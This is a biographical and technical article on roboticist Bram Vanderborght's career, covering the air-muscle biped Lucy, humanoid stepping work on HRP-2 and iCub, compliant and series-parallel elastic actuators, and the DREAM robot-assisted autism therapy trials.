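# Bram Vanderborght: the career of a Brussels roboticist, from the walking robot Lucy to the head of Brubotics

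## Engineering studies and the walking robot Lucy, 2003 to 2007

Bram Vanderborght (born 1980) is a Belgian mechanical engineer and a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking university of Brussels. He is a member of Brubotics, a VUB consortium of research groups working on robots and people. He is best known for robots that give way when pushed, including machines with springs or air-filled muscles in their joints and, more recently, soft robots whose material can close its own cuts. He has also worked on robots for autism therapy and factories.

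Vanderborght graduated in mechanical engineering from VUB with highest distinction in 2003 and stayed on as a doctoral researcher, funded by the Fund for Scientific Research Flanders (FWO). He received his doctorate in applied sciences in May 2007, according to his Vrije Universiteit Brussel staff page, *Prof. Dr. ir. Bram Vanderborght*. His doctoral research was on Lucy, a two-legged walking robot that had air muscles instead of the electric motors used in other two-legged robots.

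Lucy was a group effort that Vanderborght joined after it had begun. In the acknowledgements of *Dynamic Stabilisation of the Biped Lucy Powered by Actuators with Controllable Stiffness* (2010), the book that grew out of his thesis, he credits Björn Verrelst and Ronald Van Ham with starting the research and calls his own work "only possible by a close collaboration with the group members". The order of names on the papers gives a rough idea of who did what. Verrelst is listed first on the 2005 paper describing the robot, Van Ham on the work about the valves, and Vanderborght on the papers about controlling the walk and saving energy. Dirk Lefeber, who led the research group, supervised the thesis.

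### Stiff joints and yielding ones

An actuator is the part of a robot that produces movement. In most robots it is an electric motor, which turns fast but with little force, so engineers put gears between the motor and the joint. The gears make the joint stiff, meaning that it hardly moves when pushed. Compliance, the opposite of stiffness, is how much a joint gives way under a load.

Stiffness is useful because a compliant joint makes it harder to put a tool in an exact place or follow a set path, as *MACCEPA*, a Vrije Universiteit Brussel page on another of the group's actuators, explains. Builders of bipeds cared about exact paths even more than builders of factory arms did, because a leg in the wrong place can mean a fall. A walking robot can stay upright through static or dynamic balance. In static balance, its centre of gravity is always above a supporting foot, so it could freeze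 in mid-step and remain standing, but it walks slowly. In dynamic balance, the centre of gravity can leave the area of the feet, and the robot stays up only because its next movement prevents a fall, as when people walk. A computer can plan such a walk in advance, but the joints then have to follow the plan closely, which stiff electric drives do well.

Human legs are far more elastic than stiff robot drives. According to Fabian Bauer and colleagues, the elastic tissue in a leg absorbs shocks, redirects the body's motion like a pogo stick, and acts as a return spring that stores energy while the swinging leg changes direction. In a stiff drive, the gears take the shock of each landing and the motor has to supply every change of speed. Lucy's designers gave the biped joints whose compliance the controller could adjust, hoping to recover some of the energy.

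### The pleated muscle

The VUB group had begun studying pneumatic (air-driven) artificial muscles in 1995, when it was looking for light actuators for legged machines, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Pneumatic artificial muscles (PAMs)*. Frank Daerden developed the pleated version in his 1999 doctorate. Daerden and Lefeber (2001) set out the pleated muscle's theory and the first full measurements in *The Concept and Design of Pleated Pneumatic Artificial Muscles*.

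A pneumatic artificial muscle is a closed, flexible membrane with a fitting at each end. When air flows in, the membrane bulges sideways and draws its two ends together. The muscle can pull but not push. The most common type, the McKibben muscle, is a rubber tube inside a braided sleeve, and it has three drawbacks. The tube rubs against the braid, so the force at a given length depends on whether the muscle is shortening or lengthening, an effect called hysteresis. The muscle does not start to contract until the pressure overcomes the resistance of the rubber, typically at around 100 kPa. It also shortens by only 20 to 30 per cent.

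Daerden's membrane is a Kevlar fabric with an airtight lining, folded lengthwise into pleats around the muscle's axis. It bulges by unfolding and hardly stretches. Daerden and Lefeber built and tested a muscle that was 10 cm long and 2.5 cm across when empty, with 44 folds. It weighed 58 g, most of that in the aluminium end fittings. It shortened by 41.5 per cent, compared with a predicted 43.5 per cent, and began to work at about 10 kPa.

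The force follows from an energy balance. When the muscle shortens a little, its volume grows a little, and the work done by the air (pressure times the gain in volume) has to equal the work done on the load (force times the shortening). Volume grows with the cube of a muscle's size and length only in proportion to it, so the force must grow with the square of the length. Daerden and Lefeber write the result as

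F = p l² f(ε, l/R)

Here p is the gauge pressure (the pressure above that of the surrounding air), l is the muscle's full length, and R is its radius when empty. The contraction ε is the fraction of its length by which the muscle has shortened. The factor f is a number without units that depends on the contraction and on how slender the muscle is. It is very large at full length, where a tiny shortening adds a lot of volume, and drops to zero at maximum contraction, where further shortening would add none.

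For a muscle 10 cm long at 300 kPa, p l² is 300,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3,000 N, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The actual force is p l² times f, so the muscle pulls 3,000 N at the contraction where f equals 1. The group quoted about the same peak force for the muscles of Lucy's time, which weighed around 100 g. Daerden and Lefeber limited their tests to some 3,500 N because longer periods at higher loads snapped fibres where they entered the resin of the end fittings. The muscle reaches its peak force only near full length. In *Fast and Accurate Pressure Control Using On-Off Valves*, Van Ham, Verrelst and colleagues (2005) put the useful range at contractions of about 5 to 35 per cent, because the forces at smaller contractions overload the material and larger contractions leave little pull.

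The formula also shows that a muscle must be 41 per cent longer to double its force at the same pressure, and that it then takes in 183 per cent more air. How far a muscle can shorten depends on its shape. A muscle ten times as long as its radius can shorten by about 45 per cent, while one as wide as it is long can shorten by only 22 per cent.

Daerden and Lefeber found no lasting difference between the muscle's forces as it shortened and as it lengthened, and concluded that the pleats had eliminated friction. This was a little too optimistic, as members of the group, including Vanderborght, published a model in 2008 of the hysteresis that the pleated muscle does have. Leaks were a more pressing problem because they made the early muscles wear out too soon. For the second generation, the group used a more flexible membrane and laid separate strong fibres at the bottom of each crease to carry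 the tension. One of these muscles had raised and lowered 130 kg about 400,000 times when the researchers ended the test. Verrelst was the lead author of the paper on this redesign, and Vanderborght was a co-author. Van Ham and colleagues describe Lucy's muscles as also having fibres in the creases.

### Two muscles to a joint

Because a muscle only pulls, each joint needs a pair of them working against each other, like the biceps and triceps at the elbow. Call the pressures p₁ and p₂. The turning force, or torque, on the joint at angle θ is then

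τ = p₁ t₁(θ) − p₂ t₂(θ)

where t₁ and t₂ gather up everything fixed by the construction: the size of each muscle, its factor f at that angle, and the leverage with which it pulls. With no load on it, the joint comes to rest where the two terms cancel.

The joint's stiffness is how strongly it resists being turned away from that resting point. When the joint turns, the muscle that lengthens pulls harder and the muscle that shortens pulls less. Both changes drive the joint back, so the two pressures' contributions to stiffness add up. According to Van Ham and colleagues, a weighted difference of the pressures sets the angle and a weighted sum sets the compliance. The designer sets the weights by choosing where to attach the muscles.

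A symmetrical joint with 100 kPa in both muscles rests in the middle. At 200 kPa in both, it still rests there but is twice as stiff. If one muscle then goes to 250 kPa and the other to 150, the joint turns towards the muscle with the higher pressure, while the sum of the pressures stays the same. An ordinary geared motor cannot set position and stiffness separately in this way. The muscles also provide compliance without extra weight, and they can act on the joint directly, without gears.

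### The robot

Lucy was about 150 cm tall, weighed less than 30 kg and had an aluminium alloy frame. Each leg had a hip, a knee and an ankle, with two muscles per joint, making twelve muscles in all. The robot moved only in the sagittal plane, the vertical plane that divides a body into left and right, so its builders did not have to prevent it from falling sideways. Lucy carried its valves and local electronics, but its compressed air came from an external source and its main commands from an ordinary PC off the robot.

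Lucy could walk in static balance within a year, according to Power & Motion's *Pneumatics learns how to flex its muscles*, an undated trade article written when the group was turning to dynamic walking. Most of Vanderborght's thesis deals with dynamic walking. He had to translate goals, such as a certain speed and step length, into the opening and closing of valves many times a second.

### From a planned step to an open valve

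The chain of control begins with a trajectory generator, a program that works out how every joint should move during the coming step. It has to respect a condition on the zero moment point, the point on the floor about which the push of the ground has no tendency to tip the robot forwards or backwards. As long as this point lies within the sole, the foot stays flat on the floor. If one treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height h, the point lies at

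x − (h/g) a

where x is the horizontal position of the mass, a its forward acceleration and g the acceleration of gravity. For a mass 80 cm above the floor that speeds up at 1 m/s², the point falls about 8 cm behind the mass. A planner that asks for too much acceleration will therefore push the point off the end of the foot.

Vanderborght tried two trajectory generators. The first treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, a weight that swings over the standing foot, and lets the operator change the aims of the walk from one step to the next. It belongs to a line of work on these "objective locomotion parameters" to which Jimmy Vermeulen, also at VUB, had contributed. The second, from the Japanese roboticist Shuuji Kajita, calculates the robot's motion from the desired position of the zero moment point. It uses the planned positions of the coming steps as well as the present one, because the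 body has to start shifting before the weight passes to the next foot. Both methods greatly simplify the robot, so Vanderborght also examined how much the combined motion of its limbs disturbs the result.

A tracking controller then turns the planned motion into torques. It uses the method of computed torque, whose usual form is

τ = M (q̈* + K_v ė + K_p e) + h

Here q̈* is the planned acceleration of the joints, e is the gap between the planned and measured angles, and ė is the rate at which that gap changes. M is the inertia of the limbs, h is gravity and the other forces that depend on posture and speed, and K_v and K_p set how strongly the controller corrects an error. A model of the robot thus supplies most of the torque, and the feedback corrects only the model's errors.

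Next come the pressures. There are two of them in each joint and only one torque to produce, which leaves a free choice, and that choice is the stiffness. A convenient way to do the sum is to write the pressures as p_s + Δp and p_s − Δp. Put into the torque equation for the joint, this gives

Δp = (τ − p_s (t₁ − t₂)) / (t₁ + t₂)

The controller can set p_s for the desired stiffness and then calculate the Δp that produces the required torque. Lucy's stiffness setting stayed fixed while the robot walked.

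Commercial pressure regulators were too heavy and too slow, so Van Ham and colleagues (Vanderborght was the fourth of five authors) built their own from small on-off valves weighing 25 g each. Air at 600 kPa flows into a muscle about twice as fast as it leaves, so they gave each muscle two inlet valves and four outlet valves. They made the valves open faster by applying 35 volts to the coil for a millisecond before dropping to 5, and by removing the closing spring from the inlet valves, which air pressure alone could shut.

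When the pressure is close to the target, all the valves stay shut. One valve opens for a moderate error, and all the valves on that side open for a large one. The program checks the pressure every 723 microseconds. In simulation, the more usual method of pulsing the valves for a varying share of the time worked about as well, but this simple rule was easier to adjust by hand. With this arrangement, a muscle could fill or empty completely in under 300 milliseconds. Each muscle has six valves, so the whole robot has 72, which together weigh about 1.8 kg.

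The group tested all of this on a "virtual Lucy" before running it on the robot. This simulation combined the robot's mechanics with the behaviour of the air in its muscles and valves. This mattered because a turning joint squeezes one muscle and stretches the other, which changes the air pressure in both even if every valve is shut.

### How fast Lucy walked, and the energy question

Lucy walked in dynamic balance at up to 0.15 m/s, or about 0.5 km/h, roughly a ninth of ordinary human walking pace. Honda's ASIMO, an electric humanoid with far more funding, could run at 6 km/h by 2005.

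Vanderborght gives two reasons in the preface to his book. Lucy had to walk with flat feet, without the roll from heel to toe that lengthens a human step, and the valves could not change the pressure quickly enough for a faster walk. The second reason is compatible with the earlier paper, even though that paper has "fast" in its title. A person takes a step in about half a second. If a full change of pressure can take up to 300 milliseconds of that, little time remains for following a detailed plan.

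The low speed had a further consequence, and for the thesis a more serious one. The adjustable compliance was supposed to save energy, and at 0.15 m/s there was nothing for it to save. A swinging leg shows why. Treat it as a pendulum of mass m, with its centre of mass a distance d from the hip and a moment of inertia I, and fit a spring of stiffness K at the joint. For small swings at a steady rhythm ω, the drive has to do no work at all, friction aside, when

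K = I ω² − m g d

At this setting, the leg and spring naturally swing at the required rhythm. But the right-hand side is positive only if the leg has to swing faster than it would under gravity alone. For a weight on a half-metre rod, a full swing back and forth must take less than about 1.4 seconds. At any slower rhythm, a spring works against the drive, so the lowest available stiffness is best. Air muscles under pressure always have some stiffness, so the leg must swing faster still for this setting to be achievable.

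Vanderborght and his colleagues therefore tested the energy-saving controller on a separate rig, a single pendulum with a pair of pleated muscles. They derived a formula for the best stiffness from the desired motion and the physical properties of the pendulum, set the muscles accordingly, and used the tracking controller to correct the remaining error. Each correction uses compressed air, so a joint that nearly swings by itself needs less of it. The method worked on the pendulum, but Vanderborght states in the preface that it never ran on Lucy. Because the pendulum has one joint and does not strike the ground, the experiment supports the principle for a swinging limb but does not show how much energy a whole robot would save when it also has to carry its weight and land on its feet.

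The project did establish that a biped could keep its dynamic balance on air muscles, with a model good enough to control them through the full chain from step to valve. Work on adjustable compliance also continued despite the slow valves. By the time he completed his doctorate in July 2006, Van Ham had designed a joint that provides it with two electric servo motors and a spring instead of air.

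The thesis was a finalist for the Georges Giralt PhD Award of EURON, the European robotics research network. The thesis examiners included Martijn Wisse, who co-wrote well-known work on walking robots that use very little energy because they let their legs swing freely. Springer published the expanded version in 2010 as the third book about bipeds in its advanced robotics series. It includes a study using a very different robot, the electric humanoid HRP-2, which Vanderborght had worked on in Japan for six weeks in 2006.

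## Humanoid robots in Japan and Italy, 2006 to 2010

In May and June 2006, a year before he received his doctorate, Vanderborght worked at the Joint Japanese-French Robotics Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, on a project to make HRP-2, an electric humanoid, step over large obstacles without stopping. Björn Verrelst, his colleague from the Lucy team, spent about a year in Tsukuba on a Japanese fellowship, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Prof. dr. ir. Bjorn Verrelst*. Verrelst is the first author of both 2006 conference papers on the stepping method, and Vanderborght is the last. *Strategies for Humanoid Robots to Dynamically Walk over Large Obstacles* (Stasse, Verrelst and colleagues, 2009) is the fullest account and lists Vanderborght third of four authors.

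### Stepping over an obstacle

HRP-2 could already step over a 15 cm obstacle, but it took 40 seconds. *Stepping over obstacles with humanoid robots* (Guan, Neo and colleagues, 2006) set out the method, which kept the robot in static balance. With one foot on each side of the obstacle, HRP-2 spent about 15 seconds moving its weight from the back foot to the front one. The start and end of this shift were the hardest, because the centre of mass had to be above a single foot while the legs were spread wide.

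The new method used dynamic balance. As with Lucy, the planner had to keep the zero moment point within the area of the feet, and it used the same equation, which treats the robot as a single mass. The zero moment point falls behind a body that is speeding up, so a mass 80 cm above the floor can be 5 cm beyond the toes without tipping the robot if it accelerates forwards at 0.6 m/s² or a little more.

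The single-mass equation suits HRP-2 fairly well because 72 per cent of its mass is in its upper body. However, the equation assumes a constant height, and the robot has to lower its waist to get its legs over a tall obstacle. Stasse and colleagues therefore changed the height slowly enough for the vertical acceleration to stay small compared with gravity.

Their program first searched for a posture astride the obstacle. It started with a short step and a normal waist height, then lengthened the step and lowered the waist until the legs cleared the obstacle with a 3 cm safety margin. For a 15 cm obstacle, the step was 40 cm, twice the usual length. One posture was enough because both feet were on the ground for only 40 milliseconds, during which the body moved about 5 mm.

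The program then planned the paths of the feet. HRP-2 has flexible rubber in its feet, which let the robot tilt slightly. As a result, the swinging foot was still moving when it met the floor, and it landed with a force of 1,200 N, about twice the robot's weight. The researchers reshaped the path so that the foot slowed steadily before landing, which reduced the force to 625 N, or 1.1 times the weight.

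The program planned the body's motion in two passes. The first used the single-mass equation and Kajita's method of looking ahead to the coming steps, which Vanderborght also used on Lucy. The second calculated the zero moment point from a model of the whole robot and corrected the error. The researchers also used this correction to keep the leading knee from stretching too far. They made the robot swing its arms backwards, and the program moved the waist forwards to compensate.

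Even if the robot could stand safely astride the obstacle, it could come too close to it while moving into or out of that posture. The trailing knee, in particular, could enter the safety margin. The program's final stage checked for such collisions and, where necessary, shifted the foot backwards or raised the waist. The 15 cm obstacle required no correction.

The real HRP-2 stepped over an obstacle 15 cm high (21 per cent of its leg length) and 5 cm deep in 4 seconds. The earlier method had cleared the same height but took ten times as long. In simulation, HRP-2 cleared 25 cm, or 35 per cent of its leg length, but the simulation did not limit the speed or torque of the motors. A 20 cm obstacle was too high for the real robot. Its commercial balance controller, which the researchers had to keep, required more torque than a knee motor could supply, and this could make the safety system cut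 the power. The robot also could not yet measure obstacles with its cameras.

*Mobility of Humanoid Robots: Stepping over Large Obstacles Dynamically*, an early paper on the project, won a Best Conference Paper Award in 2006, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Later that year, at a conference in Genoa, Verrelst, Stasse and colleagues (2006) reported experiments on the robot in *Dynamically Stepping Over Obstacles by the Humanoid Robot HRP-2*.

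### The iCub and joints with springs

Vanderborght moved to Genoa in October 2007 as a postdoctoral researcher at the Italian Institute of Technology. He stayed until April 2010 with funding from the FWO, and for the last few months he was also a professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). According to VUB, he worked on compliant actuators and on iCub, a child-sized humanoid.

A European project called RobotCub had developed iCub for research on how robots, like children, might learn by handling things. Other laboratories could use its open design. *Lower body realization of the baby humanoid* (Tsagarakis, Becchi and colleagues, 2007) described the first legs and waist. Vanderborght was not an author of that paper, but he was the second of four authors on *The Mechanical Design of the New Lower Body for the Child Humanoid* (Tsagarakis, Vanderborght and colleagues, 2009), which described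 the replacement legs and waist. The new iCub was 104 cm tall, weighed less than 23 kg and had 53 degrees of freedom, or separate ways of moving.

The original iCub drove several leg joints through cables, which made it harder to maintain. In the new version, a motor drove the knee directly and supplied up to 40 Nm of torque, twice as much as before. The hip had one cable stage instead of four, and the waist took up 23 per cent less space.

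The researchers also solved a problem with measuring joint speed. The old sensors measured each joint's angle in steps of 0.088 degrees, so a controller comparing readings one millisecond apart could not measure speeds between zero and 88 degrees per second. This made slowly moving joints very hard to control. The researchers added a sensor on the motor's side of the gears, where the shaft turns 100 times as far as the joint. This reduced the smallest detectable speed to 1.7 degrees per second.

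They also put a torque sensor in each joint. The gears were still stiff, but a controller can use the torque readings to move the motor out of the way when something pushes the limb. The joint then behaves like a compliant one, as long as the controller reacts fast enough.

The Genoa group also built joints that were compliant without software. *A compact soft actuator unit for small scale human friendly robots* (2009), by Tsagarakis, Laffranchi, Vanderborght and a fourth author, presents a version for iCub of the series elastic actuator, an established design with a spring between the motor and the limb. *Variable impedance actuators* (2013), by Vanderborght, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, describes how it was built. The gear output and the limb each have three spokes, with six springs between them. When something pushes the limb, the springs give way at once, before the motor moves.

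Lucy's muscles used compressed air both to move the joint and to make it compliant, whereas the Genoa actuator used a motor for movement and springs for compliance. The Genoa design needed no air supply and avoided the slow release of air and the hysteresis that hamper air muscles. However, it needed gears, and its physical stiffness was fixed. Software could imitate a softer or harder spring by moving the motor, but in a sudden collision only the real springs provided compliance.

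The iCub's original legs allowed only basic balancing and crawling, so Parmiggiani, Metta and Tsagarakis (2012) presented a new pair intended for walking in *The mechatronic design of the new legs of the iCub robot*. The work on springs led towards COMAN, a compliant humanoid that Tsagarakis (2013) grouped with the spring unit in his lecture *Compliant Actuation Technologies for Emerging Humanoids*. Exaly's *Bram Vanderborght* (2024) lists a 2012 paper by Vanderborght on keeping COMAN balanced.

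### Changing the stiffness with a second motor

A variable-stiffness actuator with springs usually needs two motors, one for the position and one for the stiffness. In 2010, Vanderborght co-authored a paper on one such design, AwAS, with lead author Amir Jafari. Its springs act on a lever, and a motor slides them along it to change the stiffness. At twice the distance from the pivot, the springs stretch twice as far for the same small turn and have twice the leverage, so the joint is four times as stiff. Changing the stiffness takes little energy because the motor moves the springs at right angles to their pull.

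Ronald Van Ham had already designed a different solution in Brussels, the electric joint from his 2006 doctorate. It is called MACCEPA, short for Mechanically Adjustable Compliance and Controllable Equilibrium Position Actuator. Vanderborght was the second of five authors on the journal paper about it.

Vrije Universiteit Brussel explains the design with the example of a knee. A small lever arm turns about the same axis as the upper and lower leg. One motor sets the angle between the lever arm and the upper leg. A spring and cable connect the end of the lever arm to a point on the lower leg, and pull the lower leg into line with the arm. When they line up, the spring produces no torque, so this is the joint's resting position. A second motor pulls on the cable to stretch the spring in advance, which makes the joint stiffer.

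The geometry shows why this works. Let B be the length of the lever arm, C the larger distance from the axis to the cable's point on the lower leg, k the stiffness of the spring and P the amount by which the second motor has stretched it. If the lower leg is a small angle α away from its resting position, the torque pulling it back is approximately

τ = k P α B C/(C − B)

The product kP is the pull of the spring at rest. The rest of the formula is the lever arm, the perpendicular distance from the axis to the line of the spring. With a spring of 10,000 N/m, B at 3 cm, C at 10 cm and P at 1 cm, turning the leg by 10 degrees produces a restoring torque of about 0.75 Nm. If the second motor stretches the spring by 2 cm instead of 1 cm, the torque doubles, while the resting position stays the same. Unlike in AwAS, the motor has to put energy into the spring to make the joint stiffer.

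MACCEPA was first used in a biped called Veronica. A passive walker, whose legs swing without motors, has one natural walking speed, which depends on how its mass is distributed. Veronica's designers wanted to change the legs' natural swing by adjusting the springs, so that the robot could walk efficiently at different speeds. Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls this "controlled passive walking". Lucy had also been meant to save energy, but it walked too slowly to do so.

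Vanderborght was the lead author of the papers on the next version, MACCEPA 2.0, which he wrote with Van Ham and colleagues in Genoa. It replaced the lever arm with a disc whose shape determines how the torque changes as the joint bends. A designer can, for example, make the joint stiffer the further it moves, like the elastic tissue in people. The group tested it in Chobino1D, a hopping robot that jumped much higher with the spring than with the same motor alone, because the spring could store energy and release it during the jump. This was better evidence than the pendulum experiment from Vanderborght's thesis, since the robot had to lift its own weight and land, but it still had only one degree of freedom.

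### Comparing the designs

By this time there were so many compliant actuators that engineers had trouble choosing between them. Vanderborght co-wrote two reviews of the field. The earlier one was by Van Ham, Sugar and colleagues (2009), *Compliant actuator designs*, with Vanderborght as the third of five authors. It divided the designs into four groups by how they change the stiffness:

- In equilibrium-controlled stiffness, a motor moves one end of a fixed spring so that it feels softer or harder.
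- In antagonistic-controlled stiffness, two actuators pull against each other, as Lucy's muscles did.
- In structure-controlled stiffness, a mechanism changes the spring itself, for example by shortening the part that can bend.
- In mechanically controlled stiffness, a mechanism changes how far the spring is stretched in advance, as in MACCEPA.

The 2009 review described adjustable compliance as useful where a robot had to be safe around people or could save energy by matching the natural rhythm of a movement. Stiff actuators remained preferable for ordinary position-controlled work, such as picking up and placing parts.

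*Variable impedance actuators* (2013) had 25 authors from six institutions, which had worked together in a European project called VIACTORS. Vanderborght was the lead author, and the other names are in alphabetical order. Mechanical impedance is the relation between a movement imposed on a joint and the force with which the joint responds. Besides stiffness, it includes inertia and damping, which removes energy from a movement. The review therefore covered a wider range of machines than the earlier one, including joints that use software to imitate a spring.

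Software can adjust a joint's stiffness over a very wide range, and Vanderborght and his colleagues considered the technique mature. But a joint without a spring cannot store energy, and its controller is too slow to absorb a sharp blow. A spring can do both, but it tends to keep bouncing, which makes accurate control harder. The team therefore examined brakes, special fluids and other ways of adding damping.

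Each of the designs with adjustable springs had a different weakness. In the antagonistic type, both motors must work together to change either position or stiffness, so a designer cannot use a large motor for position and a small one for stiffness. In its simplest form, the joint can produce no net torque at maximum stiffness, because both sides are pulling as hard as they can. The review cited a comparison in which an antagonistic pair of spring-and-motor units used more energy than a MACCEPA for the same movement. Lever designs such as AwAS use little energy to change their stiffness, but most let the joint give way only over a limited angle.

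Vanderborght and colleagues concluded that there was probably "no winning actuator", only different best choices for different tasks. Many of the designs came from their own laboratories, so they were partly judging their own work. They also acknowledged that comparison was difficult because these actuators had no standard data sheets like those manufacturers publish for ordinary motors. The consortium proposed one in a companion paper. In 2016, a third paper, by Wolf, Grioli and colleagues, gave guidance on choosing the motors, springs and sensors for a particular task.

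## Professor in Brussels: European projects on actuators, autism therapy and self-healing robots

Vanderborght became a professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in October 2009, when he was in his twenties and had six months left in Genoa. According to VUB, he teaches mechatronics, which combines mechanics, electronics and control. In Brussels he continued to work on springy joints and, with European funding, also took up therapy for autistic children and materials that repair themselves.

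### Springs that share the load

In the adjustable joints in the 2013 review, the motor and the spring sit one behind the other, so the motor has to bear the full load on the joint, as it does in a stiff joint. Engineers can add gears or fit a bigger motor, but gears waste energy and a bigger motor is heavier.

Vanderborght proposed a way around this in a project called SPEAR. It won him a European Research Council Starting Grant, which funds early-career researchers to pursue their own ideas. SPEAR ran at VUB from 1 February 2014 to 31 January 2019 with €1,498,620 of European money, according to *Series-Parallel Elastic Actuators for Robotics*, its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

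Vanderborght took muscles as his model. Large and small ones consist of the same kind of fibre in different numbers. Robot builders, by contrast, often put the same motor in every joint, which makes some joints too strong and others too weak. In the project's objective on CORDIS, he promised a basic unit for building actuators, a "transistor for actuation".

In series-parallel elastic actuation, one motor serves several springs that lie side by side. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Series-Parallel Elastic Actuation (SPEA)* describes the sequence:

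1. The motor stretches the first spring and has to work against its pull.
2. When the spring is fully stretched, a mechanism locks it. The spring still pulls on the joint, but its force no longer passes through the motor.
3. The motor moves on to the next spring. To reduce the torque on the joint, it goes back and releases the springs one at a time.

As an illustration, take a joint that has to produce 40 Nm with four springs, each of which supplies 10 Nm when stretched. A motor in line with the joint would have to hold all 40 Nm. In the series-parallel design, it never works against more than one spring, so it needs at most

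40 / 4 = 10 Nm

Once all four springs are locked, the motor needs no torque. A motor's current is proportional to its torque, and the heat lost in its windings grows with the square of the current, so a quarter of the torque produces a sixteenth of that heat with the same motor and gears.

Stretching four weak springs in turn takes as much work as stretching one strong spring, but the motor has to travel four times as far. At the same speed, it therefore takes four times as long to build up the full torque. The design saves the most energy when a joint has to hold a load for some time, because an ordinary motor uses current even while it stands still. Gravity is often such a load, and in *Series Parallel Elastic Actuator*, Furnémont, Mathijssen and colleagues used the springs to carry part of it.

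Engineers had already placed springs beside a motor to reduce its load, but a fixed spring is always engaged, even when the robot needs to move the other way. Some designs added a clutch, which could only switch the whole spring on or off. The VUB group's first series-parallel prototype used gears with missing teeth to engage springs one by one, but it had a lot of friction and produced torque in only one direction.

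*Design of a novel intermittent self-closing mechanism* (Mathijssen, Furnemont et al., 2014) presented a better version. Glenn Mathijssen was the lead author and Vanderborght the last of six. The prototype stacked four modified copies of MACCEPA, Ronald Van Ham's joint with a lever arm and a spring. In each layer, the motor's arm pushes a small carriage attached to the spring along a curved track. The track bends at both ends so that the spring pulls the carriage into a pocket and holds it there while the arm moves on. When two springs are locked at each end, their pulls cancel and the joint rests in the middle. Locking all four at the same end shifts the resting position as far as possible to that side.

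The lock works only over a limited range, because turning the joint too far changes the direction of the spring's pull and frees the carriage. The researchers cut 18 tracks of different shapes and measured the angle at which each released the carriage. These angles closely matched their calculations, so a designer can choose a track for the range a joint needs.

With the output held still, the motor's torque was about a quarter of the torque on the joint, as expected with four springs. Pre-stretching the springs by a further 10 mm changed the joint's stiffness by 32 per cent. The experiment measured torque, not energy, and a blocked joint does no useful work, so the results do not show how much energy a moving robot would save. Mathijssen and colleagues acknowledged that the mechanism was more complex than a variable-stiffness actuator. They still had to reduce its size and weight, which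 matters for a design meant to avoid heavy motors.

By the end of the project, the team had applied the idea to artificial limbs, hopping robots and robot arms. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the efficiency gain as proven in all three but gives no figures. It also describes several new combinations of motors, springs and locks, rather than the single standard unit that Vanderborght had compared to a transistor.

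### A robot in the therapy room

From October 2011 to September 2016, Vanderborght was also research director in the department of clinical psychology and psychotherapy at Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, where he worked on robot-assisted therapy for autistic children. Autism affects social communication and often involves narrow interests and repetitive behaviour. Therapists teach social skills through many short exercises, which take a lot of their time. Robots appealed to researchers because they behave predictably, can repeat an exercise exactly and seem to hold many autistic children's attention.

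In most early studies, a hidden operator controlled the robot, so the robot saved no work. Thill, Pop and colleagues argued in *Robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorders with (partially) autonomous control* that the next step was a robot that could do more by itself. Vanderborght was the last of the five authors. Several of them then worked together on DREAM, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2019. The University of Skövde in Sweden coordinated it, Vanderborght led the VUB part, and psychologists at Babeș-Bolyai ran the clinical work.

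DREAM aimed for "supervised autonomy", in which the robot chooses its next action but a therapist can overrule it. Cameras and depth sensors around a table followed the child's gaze and movements. Software compared these with what the exercise required, and the robot praised the child or suggested another try. The VUB researchers helped develop the layer of the program that made the robot seem alive, with blinks, small movements and glances towards whatever had just happened. The software recognised children's facial expressions correctly only about 64 per cent of the time.

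The robot was NAO, a commercial humanoid 58 cm tall, according to DREAM Project's *Robotic Platform*. A first study tested a remotely controlled NAO with 11 children, and the results depended on the skill. For taking turns, the robot did as well as a human partner or better. For joint attention, which means looking at the same thing as someone else, most children did about equally well with the robot and the human. The robot did not improve imitation, which most of the children were already good at.

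*The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes the main trial, which took place in Romania between March 2017 and August 2018. The researchers randomly assigned 70 children, aged three to six, to a robot or a human partner. Nine did not continue after the first assessment, some because they already had the skills, which left 30 children with the robot and 31 with a person. Each child had eight therapy sessions, with tests before and after. The main measure was the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a standard assessment in which a specialist scores how a child communicates and plays.

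Both groups did the same exercises. In an easy imitation task, the partner waved goodbye and asked the child to do the same. In the joint attention tasks, the partner at first pointed, looked and said "look", but at the hardest level it only looked. In the turn-taking games, the child had to wait while the partner moved a picture on a touchscreen. The child had three attempts at each task before a therapist helped.

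A therapist sat at the table in both groups, and in the robot group a second therapist sat behind the child to check the robot's decisions. This made the comparison fairer and the sessions safer, but because the robot sessions still needed two therapists, the trial could not show whether a robot saves staff time.

The clinical results appeared in December 2025, more than six years after the project ended. David, Baxter and colleagues (2025) reported two randomised trials in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. Daniel David, a psychologist at Babeș-Bolyai, was the lead author, and Vanderborght was one of 20 authors. The first trial covered 69 children treated in a clinic. It appears to be the trial described above, although the paper lists 12 sessions, perhaps because it includes the assessments. The second covered 63 slightly older children,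 who had five sessions with a simpler set-up suitable for schools or homes.

In both trials, the robot did as well as standard therapy and no better. The researchers had registered the clinic trial as an equivalence trial, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders (DREAM-RCT)*. Such a trial tests whether two treatments differ by less than an amount that would matter, which gives stronger evidence than a small study that fails to find a difference, such as an interim analysis of 27 children. In that analysis, both groups had improved at imitation and turn-taking but not at joint attention, and the robot had no significant advantage.

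The robot did hold the children's attention better. In the clinic trial they smiled and made eye contact more often, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). In the second trial they also imitated the robot better than they imitated a person. Vanderborght had expected something like this. He told Robohub, a robotics news site, that autistic children respond more to social feedback from technology than from a human. However, the extra engagement did not lead to greater improvement over the course of treatment. The therapy is also meant to help children with other people, and imitating a robot is only a means to that end.

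David and colleagues compared two treatments and had no group of children without therapy. Young children develop quickly, so the trials cannot separate the effect of either treatment from what the children would have learned anyway. Other research provides good evidence for the standard therapy, so a finding of equivalence is still informative. It is less clear whether the skills last and whether children use them outside the sessions. Han, Weng and Xu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, note that studies of this kind generally lack evidence on both questions.

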